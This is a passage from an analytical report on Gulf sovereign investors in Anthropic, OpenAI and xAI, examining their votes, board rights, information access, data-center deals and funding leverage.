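A lab that found these arguments partly convincing could refuse only some Gulf investors. The most serious facts concern a security chief who is also an investor, so a lab might turn away any fund whose chairman holds a security or intelligence post. That would exclude MGX but probably not QIA, and the lab would give up much less money than if it refused the whole region.

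Such a rule is weak because Abu Dhabi has several funds. If a lab refused MGX, Mubadala could buy the shares instead, as it did in the FTX sale, and later transfer them or share the gains. To prevent this, the lab would have to treat every fund under the same ruling family as one investor, which would mean refusing Abu Dhabi altogether.

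## Votes, board seats and information rights in each lab

A lab that accepts Gulf money chooses which rights to sell along with the claim on its profits. Anthropic's share classes, which became public with its listing in late 2026, give a Gulf fund at most a small vote. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Elon Musk holds most of the power at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Outsiders know much less about what private information the funds receive, and that information could be more valuable to a government than a vote.

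### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before listing its shares, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote a share, 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
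| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1 percent | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None, but it elects most of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

General matters are questions a company puts to all its shareholders, such as electing some of the directors. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon and Google together own 28.4 percent of Anthropic after the listing. All of their shares are Class N. If MGX's shares are Class A, its stake of between 1 and 2 percent gives it more votes on general matters than both of them.

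The Class F share does the most to limit outside investors. Its voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1 percent of the general votes however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus. A fund that bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 percent. Dario Amodei doesn't control the Class F share alone, because each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC and a majority normally decides.

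Anthropic added the founders' share late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the filing and finds no founders' share in the first, which the company submitted around the start of June. MGX had already made its last private purchase by then, and adding the share roughly halved the general votes of every existing Class A holder. MGX then bought more stock in the listing, when the terms were public, so it evidently wasn't buying for the votes, though it might have wanted something besides profit.

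MGX and Qatar probably hold Class A shares, because Anthropic reserves Class N mainly for strategic business partners and both funds came in as financial investors. The prospectus's list of major holders doesn't confirm this, because it omits investors who own less than 5 percent and aren't selling shares in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO: AMZN, GOOGL Take On Greater AI Risk-Reward*.

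Part of MGX's stake might also have started as non-voting shares. Amodei had given Sam Bankman-Fried non-voting shares, and Mubadala bought its large block from FTX's bankruptcy estate. Class N shares now generally convert to Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but the terms may have been different for the FTX sale in 2024. Any later transfer from Mubadala to MGX might not count as a sale to an unaffiliated buyer, because Mubadala helped found MGX.

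### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects at least four of the seven members of Anthropic's board, and the holders of Class A and Class F shares together elect the rest. Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of the votes in those elections, so the founders can fill the remaining seats without anyone else's support.

The directors include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, who chairs the board. Press accounts of the filing also name Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Christopher Liddell, a former Trump White House official; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. None of them comes from a Gulf fund. Before the listing, the Trust chose Hastings and Narasimhan, and stockholders chose Dario Amodei and Razavi. Outside observers were unsure whether Daniela Amodei's seat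 counted as one of the Trust's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calls one of the Trust's majority seats "trickier" than the others.

Razavi's seat shows that a financial investor can get a director at Anthropic. Her firm, Spark, has put $777 million into the company since 2023, according to figures compiled by Asianet Newsable, and its stake was worth about $7 billion. MGX's stake is worth about three times as much. An early investor can often negotiate a seat that a later, richer one can't, and Anthropic may also have been unwilling to give one to a foreign government. Razavi now depends on the founders' votes to keep her seat, and a Gulf nominee would too.

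A fund that wanted a board seat would also need the nominating committee to pick its candidate. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to run this committee, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan and Liddell make up a separate committee on safety and risk. Its papers are probably among the most sensitive that any director sees, so a Gulf director on that committee would worry critics much more than a Gulf fund's vote.

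### How large is MGX's vote?

MGX's reported gain implies that it owns at least 206 million shares, about 1.1 percent of Anthropic's fully diluted total. If Class A holders have 49.9 percent of the general votes, a first estimate of MGX's voting share is 1.1 percent of that, or a little under 0.6 percent of all general votes.

This figure is too low because the fully diluted count includes many shares that can't vote yet. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a repost of market commentary, lists about 13.20 billion shares outstanding after the offering. The rest of the count is 1.77 billion employee options, 1.07 billion unvested stock units and 2.05 billion shares that Anthropic has set aside for future grants.

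The Class A count also excludes Class N shares. Amazon's 1.92 billion Class N shares are 33.9 percent of that class, so the class contains about 5.66 billion shares. Subtracting them from 13.20 billion leaves about 7.54 billion Class A shares. As a check, Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering* puts Amodei's holding after the listing at 241.9 million shares, or 3.2 percent of Class A, which implies a total of 7.56 billion.

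| If MGX owns | Basis | Part of Class A | Part of general votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 million shares | The minimum | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 249 million | It took over the FTX block | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 281 million | It paid the February 2026 price on average | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 249 million, of which 167 million can't vote | It took over the FTX block, still without votes | 1.1% | 0.5% |

MGX probably holds between 1.4 and 1.9 percent of the vote, two to three times the first estimate. Each founder's personal shares carry 1.6 percent, so MGX's stake in Anthropic is worth about as much as one founder's and carries about as many ordinary votes. But MGX has no say in how Founder LLC casts the 50.1 percent attached to the Class F share. Together, that share and the seven founders' own shares carry about 61 percent of the vote.

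The prospectus lists no Gulf investor among the major holders, which puts a rough ceiling on MGX's stake. Companies must normally name anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting stock. The founders' percentages imply about 6.7 billion Class A shares before the offering, so MGX could have owned up to about 335 million of them without being named.

Qatar's vote is harder to estimate because no source gives the size of its stake. *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* (Darasha, 2026) reports that it bought into the rounds of September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. If its shares are Class A, each $1 billion spent in September 2025 now carries about 0.5 percent of the general votes, compared with 0.1 percent for the same sum spent in May 2026.

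All these percentages will probably shrink, because employees will exercise options and Amazon or Google may sell Class N shares, which gain votes when sold. If every Class N share became Class A, MGX's minimum holding would carry 0.8 percent of the votes instead of 1.4 percent.

### When Gulf votes could count

The founders can outvote all other shareholders on general matters, so a Gulf fund's votes can't change a result while the founders agree. Those votes could matter if the founders were deadlocked, because Founder LLC then generally casts the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough Class A holders take part. If two-thirds of the Class A votes favored a merger, two-thirds of the Class F votes would too, and the Class A holders would in effect decide. MGX's weight would double to about 3.3 percent on the middle estimate, or 6.6 percent if only half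 of the Class A shares voted.

A deadlock should be rare, because seven people who all vote yes or no can't tie. It would take an abstention, a departure or a decision that needs more than a simple majority. Even then, a fund with 3 percent could tip only a close vote.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. At least five of the seven founders would have to leave to trigger this, and the founders would keep their votes for about a year and a half after those departures. The share also lapses if Founder LLC dissolves, but it has no fixed expiry date, so the arrangement could last for decades.

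After that, Class A holders would elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only part of it in any year. A Gulf fund could then gain more influence by buying shares on the stock market, but 10 percent of Class A would cost about $73 billion at the first day's closing price, or roughly seven years of MGX's planned spending.

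Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law usually gives a class of stock a separate vote on changes that would damage its rights. The Class F share wouldn't count in such a vote, but MGX would have only a few percent of Class A and would need many other holders to vote with it to block a change.

This structure reassures people who fear Gulf control, but it equally limits shareholders who object to Gulf investment. If a pension fund disliked co-owning Anthropic with Sheikh Tahnoon's company and proposed that Anthropic publish its agreements with MGX, the founders alone could defeat the proposal. An investor who wants something from Anthropic also has few people to persuade, because four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share and two of the seven run the company.

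### Can shareholders remove the Trust?

Anthropic created the Trust as "an independent body of five financially disinterested members" (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Trustees can't have a financial stake in the company, and they choose their own successors, so an investor can neither join the Trust nor vote on who does. The Trust can elect and remove its directors, but it doesn't run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it can't dismiss Amodei directly, since that decision belongs to the directors.

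Under the Trust's original design, a supermajority of stockholders could get around the Trust by changing the arrangement, though the required supermajority would grow over time, lawyers who helped build it wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A Gulf fund with voting shares could have contributed only a small part of such a vote.

*Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the charter that applied before the listing, argues instead that the Class T stock would last until the Trust itself chose to convert it, and that the company couldn't disempower the Trust in the meantime. The author found this surprising enough to doubt it. The post also cites a clause requiring Anthropic to give the Trust five days' notice before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the voting power. The author wanted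 a threshold of 2 percent, but even that might not have covered MGX's purchases, which seem to have totaled less than 2 percent.

The listing changed who can overrule Anthropic's Trust. On thezvi's reading of the new filing, the founders and employees can do it together, with employees voting through Class E in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Outside investors have no say in this, so a Gulf government that found the Trust's directors obstructive would have to win over the founders and staff. The Trust becomes harder to overrule once the Class E and Class F shares lapse together. thezvi expects it to run the company from then on but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This makes little difference to a Gulf shareholder, which has no vote on the trustees or their directors.

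### What Anthropic tells its investors

Large investors in a private American company usually have a contractual right to its quarterly and annual accounts, and often to its budget. The contract that venture capital lawyers commonly use as a template lets the company withhold trade secrets. If MGX and Qatar had terms like these, they saw Anthropic's spending plans but not its models. It isn't established whether they had such terms or whether either negotiated for more.

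A government that knows when a lab plans to double its spending on computing power can estimate when the next large model will arrive. Anthropic's IPO prospectus made much of this information public. SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO: Expected Valuation, Timeline and Investment Options* reports from it that the company's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025. Anthropic also disclosed commitments to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes. An information right limited to Anthropic's finances is therefore worth much less than it was a year ago.

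Anthropic could still lawfully brief MGX in private about an unreleased model if MGX agreed to keep the information confidential, because the securities rules against giving some shareholders news before others make an exception for such agreements. MGX couldn't then trade Anthropic shares until the news was public. That would be inconvenient for a fund whose board has discussed selling holdings, but it would matter little to a government that cares more about the model than the share price.

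MGX or Qatar may also have registration rights, which require a company to register an investor's shares for public sale. These rights are common among private investors and affect when a fund can sell its shares, but they give it no say in how the company is run and no information about its technology.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is still private, so no prospectus describes its investors' rights. It was due to list later in 2026, but Sam Altman said it had delayed the offering to address safety concerns, Business Today reports.

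When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint all of the corporation's directors and replace them at any time. The foundation owned about 26 percent of the business then, slightly less than Microsoft, and its stake fell to about 22 percent if it bought nothing in the $122 billion round of March 2026. Its control comes from special rights that don't depend on the size of its stake. MGX co-led the March round but couldn't elect any directors.

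A nonprofit has no shareholders, so investors can't vote out the foundation's own directors either. On paper, this excludes a Gulf fund more completely than Anthropic's structure does, because Class A holders at Anthropic help elect some of the board.

OpenAI's history shows that a lab's formal structure is an unreliable guide to its investors' influence. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, which it had the right to do without a vote by investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who owned shares, and that two of the directors who had fired him resigned. Anthropic's lawyer, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that this couldn't happen at Anthropic. Under the 2026 share classes, Anthropic's founders and employees have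 a formal way to overrule the Trust, so they would need less help from investors to do so.

MGX invested in OpenAI after that crisis, on terms that, according to press reports in October 2024, let investors reclaim their money if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring within two years. This gave even investors without votes financial leverage over the lab's choice of legal form. The right no longer applied once the restructuring was complete. It is unclear whether MGX received information rights, a board observer or a side letter with its later investments.

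### OpenAI's rule on backing rivals

In October 2024, the press reported that OpenAI had asked its investors not to fund certain competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. Altman later gave a narrower account during his legal fight with Musk, saying that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information had been warned they would lose it if they made non-passive investments in rivals.

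MGX now owns shares in all three labs, so either the rule doesn't apply to it or it has lost its access to OpenAI's confidential information. The rule wouldn't apply if MGX never had continuing access, or if OpenAI regards MGX's shares in Anthropic and SpaceX as passive. It isn't public which of these is true. If MGX has kept its access, one Gulf fund would be receiving private information from OpenAI while owning part of its main competitor.

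MGX co-led Anthropic's round in February 2026 and OpenAI's in March, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't very troubled by the Anthropic investment. Co-leading a round is more than a passive investor needs to do, though MGX could still hold the shares passively once the deal has closed. OpenAI might also have been reluctant to enforce the rule against a fund that was helping it raise $122 billion.

OpenAI's warning against backing its rivals applies only to its own investors. Semafor names neither Qatar's fund nor HUMAIN as one, so the warning gives them no reason to avoid those rivals. It isn't established whether Anthropic has a similar rule.

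Even strict enforcement would solve only part of the problem, because the rule is meant to keep one lab's secrets from another. A state fund that invested in OpenAI alone would keep its access, even if its chairman were also a national security adviser. An investor that lost access would still have the information it had already received.

MGX's board also reviews its stakes in competing labs together. At the October 2026 meeting, the directors reviewed Anthropic and SpaceX and noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI, Varghese reports. They could have learned this from the press, which had covered both companies' sales for months. But if either lab sends MGX private accounts, the same few people could compare them with what they know about its rival. MGX may assign a separate team to each lab and keep their files apart, as a careful fund would, but all the teams would still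 report to a board chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon.

### xAI and SpaceX

Qatar, Oman, Kingdom Holding, MGX and HUMAIN bought xAI shares before SpaceX absorbed the company in early 2026. It isn't clear which votes and information rights came with those shares, but they probably matter little now, because a merger normally cancels the old shares and the rights attached to them. A side letter with xAI would survive only if its terms provided for it or SpaceX agreed to honor it.

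HUMAIN is the only one of the five that has publicly claimed a large position. It called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI after investing $3 billion in the company's $20 billion funding round, but its stake was almost certainly well below 5 percent, too small to carry much voting power. If $3 billion had bought 5 percent, xAI would have been worth only $60 billion, and the new investors would have taken a third of the company. Accountants usually presume that an investor has significant influence at 20 percent, and a stake that size would have valued xAI at $15 billion, less than it raised in the round.

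The merger then shrank HUMAIN's stake to perhaps 0.3 percent of SpaceX. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, SpaceX's listing "concentrated power with Musk", whereas Anthropic plans to share control among seven founders. If Musk's shares carry extra votes, HUMAIN's share of the vote is even smaller than its stake. SpaceX's shareholders elect only SpaceX's board, and SpaceX, as the parent company, decides who runs xAI.

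Gulf investors have the weakest formal position at SpaceX because Musk controls the company, but his control also makes it simplest for them to gain influence informally. A fund would need to persuade only Musk, who has no foundation or trust above him and has taken money from Gulf investors in several rounds. At Anthropic it would have to persuade several founders, and any director the Trust elected might object.

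### What Gulf shareholders hold in each lab

| Right | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX, owner of xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on general matters | Probably held: 1.4 to 1.9 percent for MGX, unknown for Qatar | Unknown | Held, but very small: about 0.3 percent at most for HUMAIN if its stake had doubled in value |
| Power to choose directors | Ruled out while the founders agree; the Trust always elects most of the board | Ruled out: the foundation appoints all of them | Negligible beside Musk |
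| Board seat | None among the directors named above | Only if the foundation grants one | Unknown |
| Board observer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Private financial information | Contractual rights usually end at listing | Unknown, and subject to the rule on rivals | Contractual rights usually end at listing |
| Private technical information | Unknown | Unknown, and subject to the rule on rivals | Unknown |
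| Pro rata right | Usually ends at listing | Unknown, though MGX has invested repeatedly | Usually ends at listing |
| Side letter | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

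## Models, computing power and data-center sites tied to the money

A government that wants to use a lab's models in its ministries, or to have the lab's computers on its own soil, needs a contract, which it can't get through a shareholder vote. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have signed such contracts with labs they part-own, but it is hard to tell whether their shares helped. No public document makes a share purchase a condition of any of these deals, and most of the evidence for a connection is that the investments and contracts happened close together and involved the same people.

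| Lab | Gulf investor | Commercial deal | What the investor's country gets | Known link between deal and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX, from October 2024 | Stargate UAE, May 2025; four agreements, November 2026 | Data centers at home, and OpenAI's models for government, business and schools | Timing, and people with roles on both sides |
| xAI | HUMAIN, early 2026 | Planned 500-megawatt data center and national use of Grok, November 2025 | The same, but mostly still on paper | HUMAIN's remark that the investment "builds on" the partnership |
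| Anthropic | Mubadala in 2024, QIA from 2025, MGX from 2026 | No known Gulf data center; signs of staff accounts at G42 and MGX | Use of Claude, apparently as an ordinary customer | None |
| Mistral | MGX, as part-owner of the Campus AI site | Priority access to the site's computing power | A share in a French data-center business | One partnership covers both |

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt group of data centers that OpenAI and its partners plan to open in Abu Dhabi, inside a five-gigawatt campus that is also planned. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) When the partners announced it in May 2025, they said that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and the American software company Oracle would operate it. Khazna, the company putting up the buildings, is a holding of MGX's $49 billion fund. MGX therefore owns part of both OpenAI and the company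 constructing OpenAI's data center, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. Khazna presumably owns the buildings, since it talks of handing capacity over to customers, but it is less clear who will own the chips inside them.

Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment in them by August 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Khazna's chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, expected to hand over capacity before the end of the year. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes this first phase as almost finished. Neither article reports that OpenAI is using the buildings yet, so the working capacity is unconfirmed. If both buildings open in 2026, they will provide a fifth of Stargate UAE's capacity and 4 percent of the campus's.

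The rest of the Abu Dhabi campus may not be built as planned. During the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and Iran named the campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a later Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. This would make the computers harder to destroy, but the UAE would still control the electricity and permits at every site.

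The UAE is also committing a lot to its tenants. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Once the government has built power stations for a few American companies, it will need them to stay, which gives OpenAI some bargaining power too.

In the 2025 announcement, OpenAI also said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. People there could already use ChatGPT, so it wasn't obvious what this added. The agreements OpenAI signed eighteen months later are more specific.

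### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, after meeting the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled. The broadest is a five-year deal with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, to bring OpenAI's Frontier platform to government, businesses and schools across the UAE, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Inception42 will supply consultants, and OpenAI will supply engineering expertise. The state oil company, ADNOC, will also use OpenAI's models. So will Mubadala, which co-founded the OpenAI investor MGX and wants help finding investments and judging their risks.

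Under the fourth agreement, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi government are converting a set of regulations into a form that AI systems can read and use to help officials check permit and certificate applications. An official still makes each decision and can trace the AI's assessment back to the rule behind it. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* notes that the work so far consists of one pilot, on food imports.

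The pilot is small, but OpenAI's models already run inside the UAE. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that they run on chips in data centers there, through what OpenAI calls its local inference service. (Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.) A copy of the models' weights must therefore be on computers in the UAE. OpenAI can encrypt the copy and limit who gets near the hardware, though the announcements don't describe its precautions. Amodei wanted to avoid this exposure when he ruled out Gulf data centers.

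OpenAI signed its Abu Dhabi agreements while asking Emirati state investors for billions of dollars, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Infobae, *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026). MGX was among the investors it approached. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, puts the funding round at $20 billion to $30 billion. Neither report claims that the funds asked for the agreements in return for investing. The official announcement gave no contract values, so outsiders can't check whether Abu Dhabi got a better price than another customer would have.

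The timing of the ADNOC deal also has an ordinary explanation, since Altman signed it while in Abu Dhabi for ADIPEC, a large oil and gas conference. OpenAI's relationship with the UAE is also older than the shareholding. Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, said in WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026) that company executives began talking with UAE officials about chips and energy in 2023. MGX didn't exist until the next year.

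If Solaimani is right, MGX's shares can't have given Abu Dhabi its initial access to OpenAI. But he was speaking to the state news agency of a government that is OpenAI's customer, and early talks about chips and energy could easily have covered who would pay for them. The shares, the campus and the software contracts may all have come out of one long negotiation, in which case it makes little sense to ask which of them secured the others.

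The only formal link is the UAE's promise to match its campus with investment in American data centers, possibly including the US Stargate venture. The promise doesn't require MGX to buy OpenAI shares or OpenAI to sell them.

### HUMAIN, xAI and Grok

In Saudi Arabia, the commercial deal came before the shareholding. On November 19, 2025, Elon Musk announced at an investment forum in Washington that xAI would develop a 500-megawatt data center with Nvidia chips in the kingdom with HUMAIN, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). It would be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States. The framework agreement also covered a network of smaller sites and the use of Grok, xAI's model, across the country, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. HUMAIN planned to add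 Grok to its platform, HUMAIN ONE, for government and private users.

About three months later, HUMAIN announced its $3 billion investment, which it said "builds on" the data-center partnership and made it a shareholder as well as a strategic partner. Saudi Arabia could not have used this stake to get the data center, because the partnership came first. xAI may still have agreed to the site because it expected the money, or HUMAIN may equally have wanted a share of the profits of a company it was about to help grow. HUMAIN's press release is consistent with both explanations and does not mention either deal being conditional on the other.

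HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, now plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more for companies that commit to running some of their computing in Saudi data centers or bringing staff to the kingdom, according to Martin (2026), in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. "We don't do passive investments, that will never happen," Amin said. He was describing the new fund, not the xAI purchase, but xAI had already made the kind of commitment the fund will require.

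This is the clearest public statement by any Gulf investor that its money comes with commercial terms. Amin uses "passive" in a slightly different sense from this report, since a company could promise to rent Saudi computers without giving HUMAIN a board seat or any technical secrets. But that promise would break Amodei's rule that Gulf investments be "purely financial". To take money from Amin's fund, Anthropic would have to meet one of two conditions: open a Saudi data center or move staff there.

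A lab's promise to rent computing power is valuable to HUMAIN because the company can borrow against it. Amin said that lenders accept HUMAIN's contracts with large technology firms as security. In Martin's *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (2026), Amin put the industry's average building cost at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt and said he wanted 30 percent of HUMAIN's financing to come from shareholders. At those rates, a 500-megawatt site would cost about $6 billion, apparently before the chips. HUMAIN's owners would supply $1.8 billion, and lenders and outside investors would provide the other $4.2 billion, largely because a tenant had signed. A fund that buys a lab's shares and obtains such a contract could profit from the shares and also build much more cheaply.

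It isn't public whether xAI has signed a contract of this kind, and no report shows that the 500-megawatt site has opened. The site would have more capacity than all of Saudi Arabia's data centers combined had in the first quarter of 2026, which was 467 megawatts according to official figures in Hancock (2026), *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*.

HUMAIN's latest steps are much smaller. In October it announced plans for another 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer might be xAI, but nothing shows that it is. In November a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million, partly for about 25 megawatts of chips, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand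 Saudi AI infrastructure*. The same report says Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of HUMAIN on November 1, leaving PIF with 51 percent.

Evidence that Saudi Arabia has adopted Grok nationally is just as thin. When Amin explained in September how HUMAIN would secure its own supply of AI, he said open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were "the strategy to guarantee sovereignty" in the short term. He named partnerships with Mistral and the American company Reflection AI but did not mention Grok in that answer. Martin notes that HUMAIN has also built a platform on M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

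Amin was answering a question about the United States temporarily cutting people off from some models. His answer suggests why owning shares in a lab is a poor way to secure its technology. HUMAIN can keep running a model it has downloaded, whatever the American government decides. If it can reach a model only through the lab's own service, the lab or the government can end that access without the consent of a shareholder with 1 percent.

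Saudi Arabia's PIF has disclosed a $26 billion holding in SpaceX, xAI's parent, Martin reports. That is about 1.5 percent of the company at its listing valuation. HUMAIN's $3 billion investment would have had to grow nearly ninefold to account for the whole holding, so PIF probably has other SpaceX shares too. Even so, the kingdom has little formal say in the company because Musk controls it.

### Claude at G42 and MGX

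No Anthropic data center in the Gulf was known when Qatar's fund and MGX invested, and none has become known since. The only public sign of a commercial relationship is in domain name records. The Intercept examined those of G42 and MGX and found that both had configured their systems so staff could use Anthropic's tools, including Claude.

The domain name system is the public directory that matches website names to numerical addresses. Companies also use it to prove to software suppliers that they own a name. Typically the supplier issues a code, the company's technicians add it to its public records, and the supplier checks that it is there. The company can then manage accounts for everyone with an email address at that name. Anyone can look up these records, so an outsider can often tell which software a company has set up.

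Such a record is good evidence that somebody with control over G42's systems arranged for staff to use Claude. It doesn't show how many people use Claude, what they use it for, the price, or whether Anthropic relaxed any of its rules. The record can also outlast the use, because companies often leave old codes in place after a trial ends. The method can miss a company that uses Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, since that doesn't require adding any code from Anthropic.

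The most likely explanation is commercial. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses in the UAE, and an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic would naturally want to try the product. G42's case is more interesting because it appears to have set up Claude, a competitor's model, while building OpenAI's data center. Ordinary technology companies do the same, so a shareholding isn't needed to explain it. It would be more troubling if G42 had used a Claude model before other customers could, or for surveillance, but the records don't show whether it did either.

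### Campus AI in France

Mistral will have priority on computing power at Campus AI, a data-center project near Paris that the lab part-owns with MGX, Nvidia and the French state investment bank. If demand exceeded the site's capacity, other customers would have to share whatever Mistral left. The partners haven't published how much capacity the promise covers, at what price, or for how long.

MGX's position here is more like a landlord's than a shareholder's. If the partners disagreed about expanding the site, MGX could delay capacity that Mistral was counting on, provided its ownership share gives it enough votes. Mistral has some protection because it owns part of the project and the French state bank is unlikely to side with Abu Dhabi against a French lab. The buildings are in France, so the UAE can't seize them or cut off their power. OpenAI would have none of these protections at a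 site in Abu Dhabi.

### Five kinds of access a state shareholder might want

| Kind of access | What a government could do with it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority capacity | Run models when chips are scarce and others have to wait | Promised to Mistral, a lab; none found for a Gulf government |
| Custom models | Get a model adjusted to its language, laws or political limits | OpenAI and Inception42 will build products together; the November announcements mention no specially trained model |
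| Staff exchange | Learn how the lab's engineers work | OpenAI will supply engineering help in the UAE, and HUMAIN asks for staff in Saudi Arabia; no sign of Gulf staff working inside a lab |
| Early access | Test a model's abilities before rivals or the public | None found |
| Relaxed usage rules | Use a model for surveillance or other banned purposes | None found |

Some official statements make access sound more privileged than it is. ADNOC's chief executive called the company the first in the energy industry to deploy OpenAI's frontier technology. That is an advertising claim, and it doesn't mean that ADNOC gets models before they are released.

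Relaxed rules would be the most serious of the five and the hardest for outsiders to detect. OpenAI's five-year agreement puts Inception42 between the lab and many of its Emirati users. If a police department used the software to sort dissidents' messages, Inception42's consultants might well notice before OpenAI did. They work for a subsidiary of G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. OpenAI could require access to usage logs from the computers in the UAE or audit government customers itself, but the announcements don't say whether it has done either. Using the software to check food imports is harmless and doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a request from the security services.

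### Would the Gulf get this access without the shares?

A large customer has power over a supplier even if it owns no shares, because it can take its business elsewhere. The host of a data center has more power, since it also controls the site. To show that shareholding matters, a critic would need a case in which an investor got something that a customer or host of the same size would not have gotten.

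Several public cases, however, suggest that owning shares is neither necessary for access nor enough to get it. HUMAIN has deals with Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Adobe and Cisco, and none of these deals is known to have depended on HUMAIN owning shares in the company. It also has a partnership with Mistral. Amin says that Saudi data centers are about 30 percent cheaper for customers than those elsewhere, and if that is even roughly true, a lab short of computing power has a good reason to go there. Qatar owns shares in Anthropic and xAI but seems to have received nothing like the Emirati or Saudi agreements.

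They could still help, because the same few people in Abu Dhabi are involved throughout. When OpenAI negotiates with Inception42, it is dealing with a company whose ultimate chairman also chairs MGX. A Japanese bank buying the same software would not have that advantage.

Anthropic would be the best company to examine for this effect, because Amodei set out beforehand what he would refuse. If Anthropic opened a data center in Abu Dhabi, cheap electricity and a shortage of chips might explain it, but MGX's shares in the company would be a much more likely reason if American sites were available at a similar cost.

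## Whether the need for more capital gives investors leverage

A Gulf fund can't outvote Anthropic's founders or appoint a director of OpenAI, but it can decline to join the next funding round. Amodei conceded in his memo that this might give an investor some "soft power". The strength of the threat depends on how much of the money the fund supplies, whether another investor would replace it, how long the lab can wait, and whether the fund would really stay away.

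### What it costs to lose an investor

Suppose a lab worth $1.25 trillion wants to raise $30 billion. The new investors get 2.34 percent of the company. Now suppose a Gulf fund asks for a favor, the lab refuses, the fund drops out, and the lab has to cut its share price by 5 percent to fill the round. The new investors then get 2.46 percent, and the extra 0.12 percent costs the existing shareholders about $1.5 billion. A lab that cared only about money would refuse any favor that cost more than that, and might grant a cheaper one.

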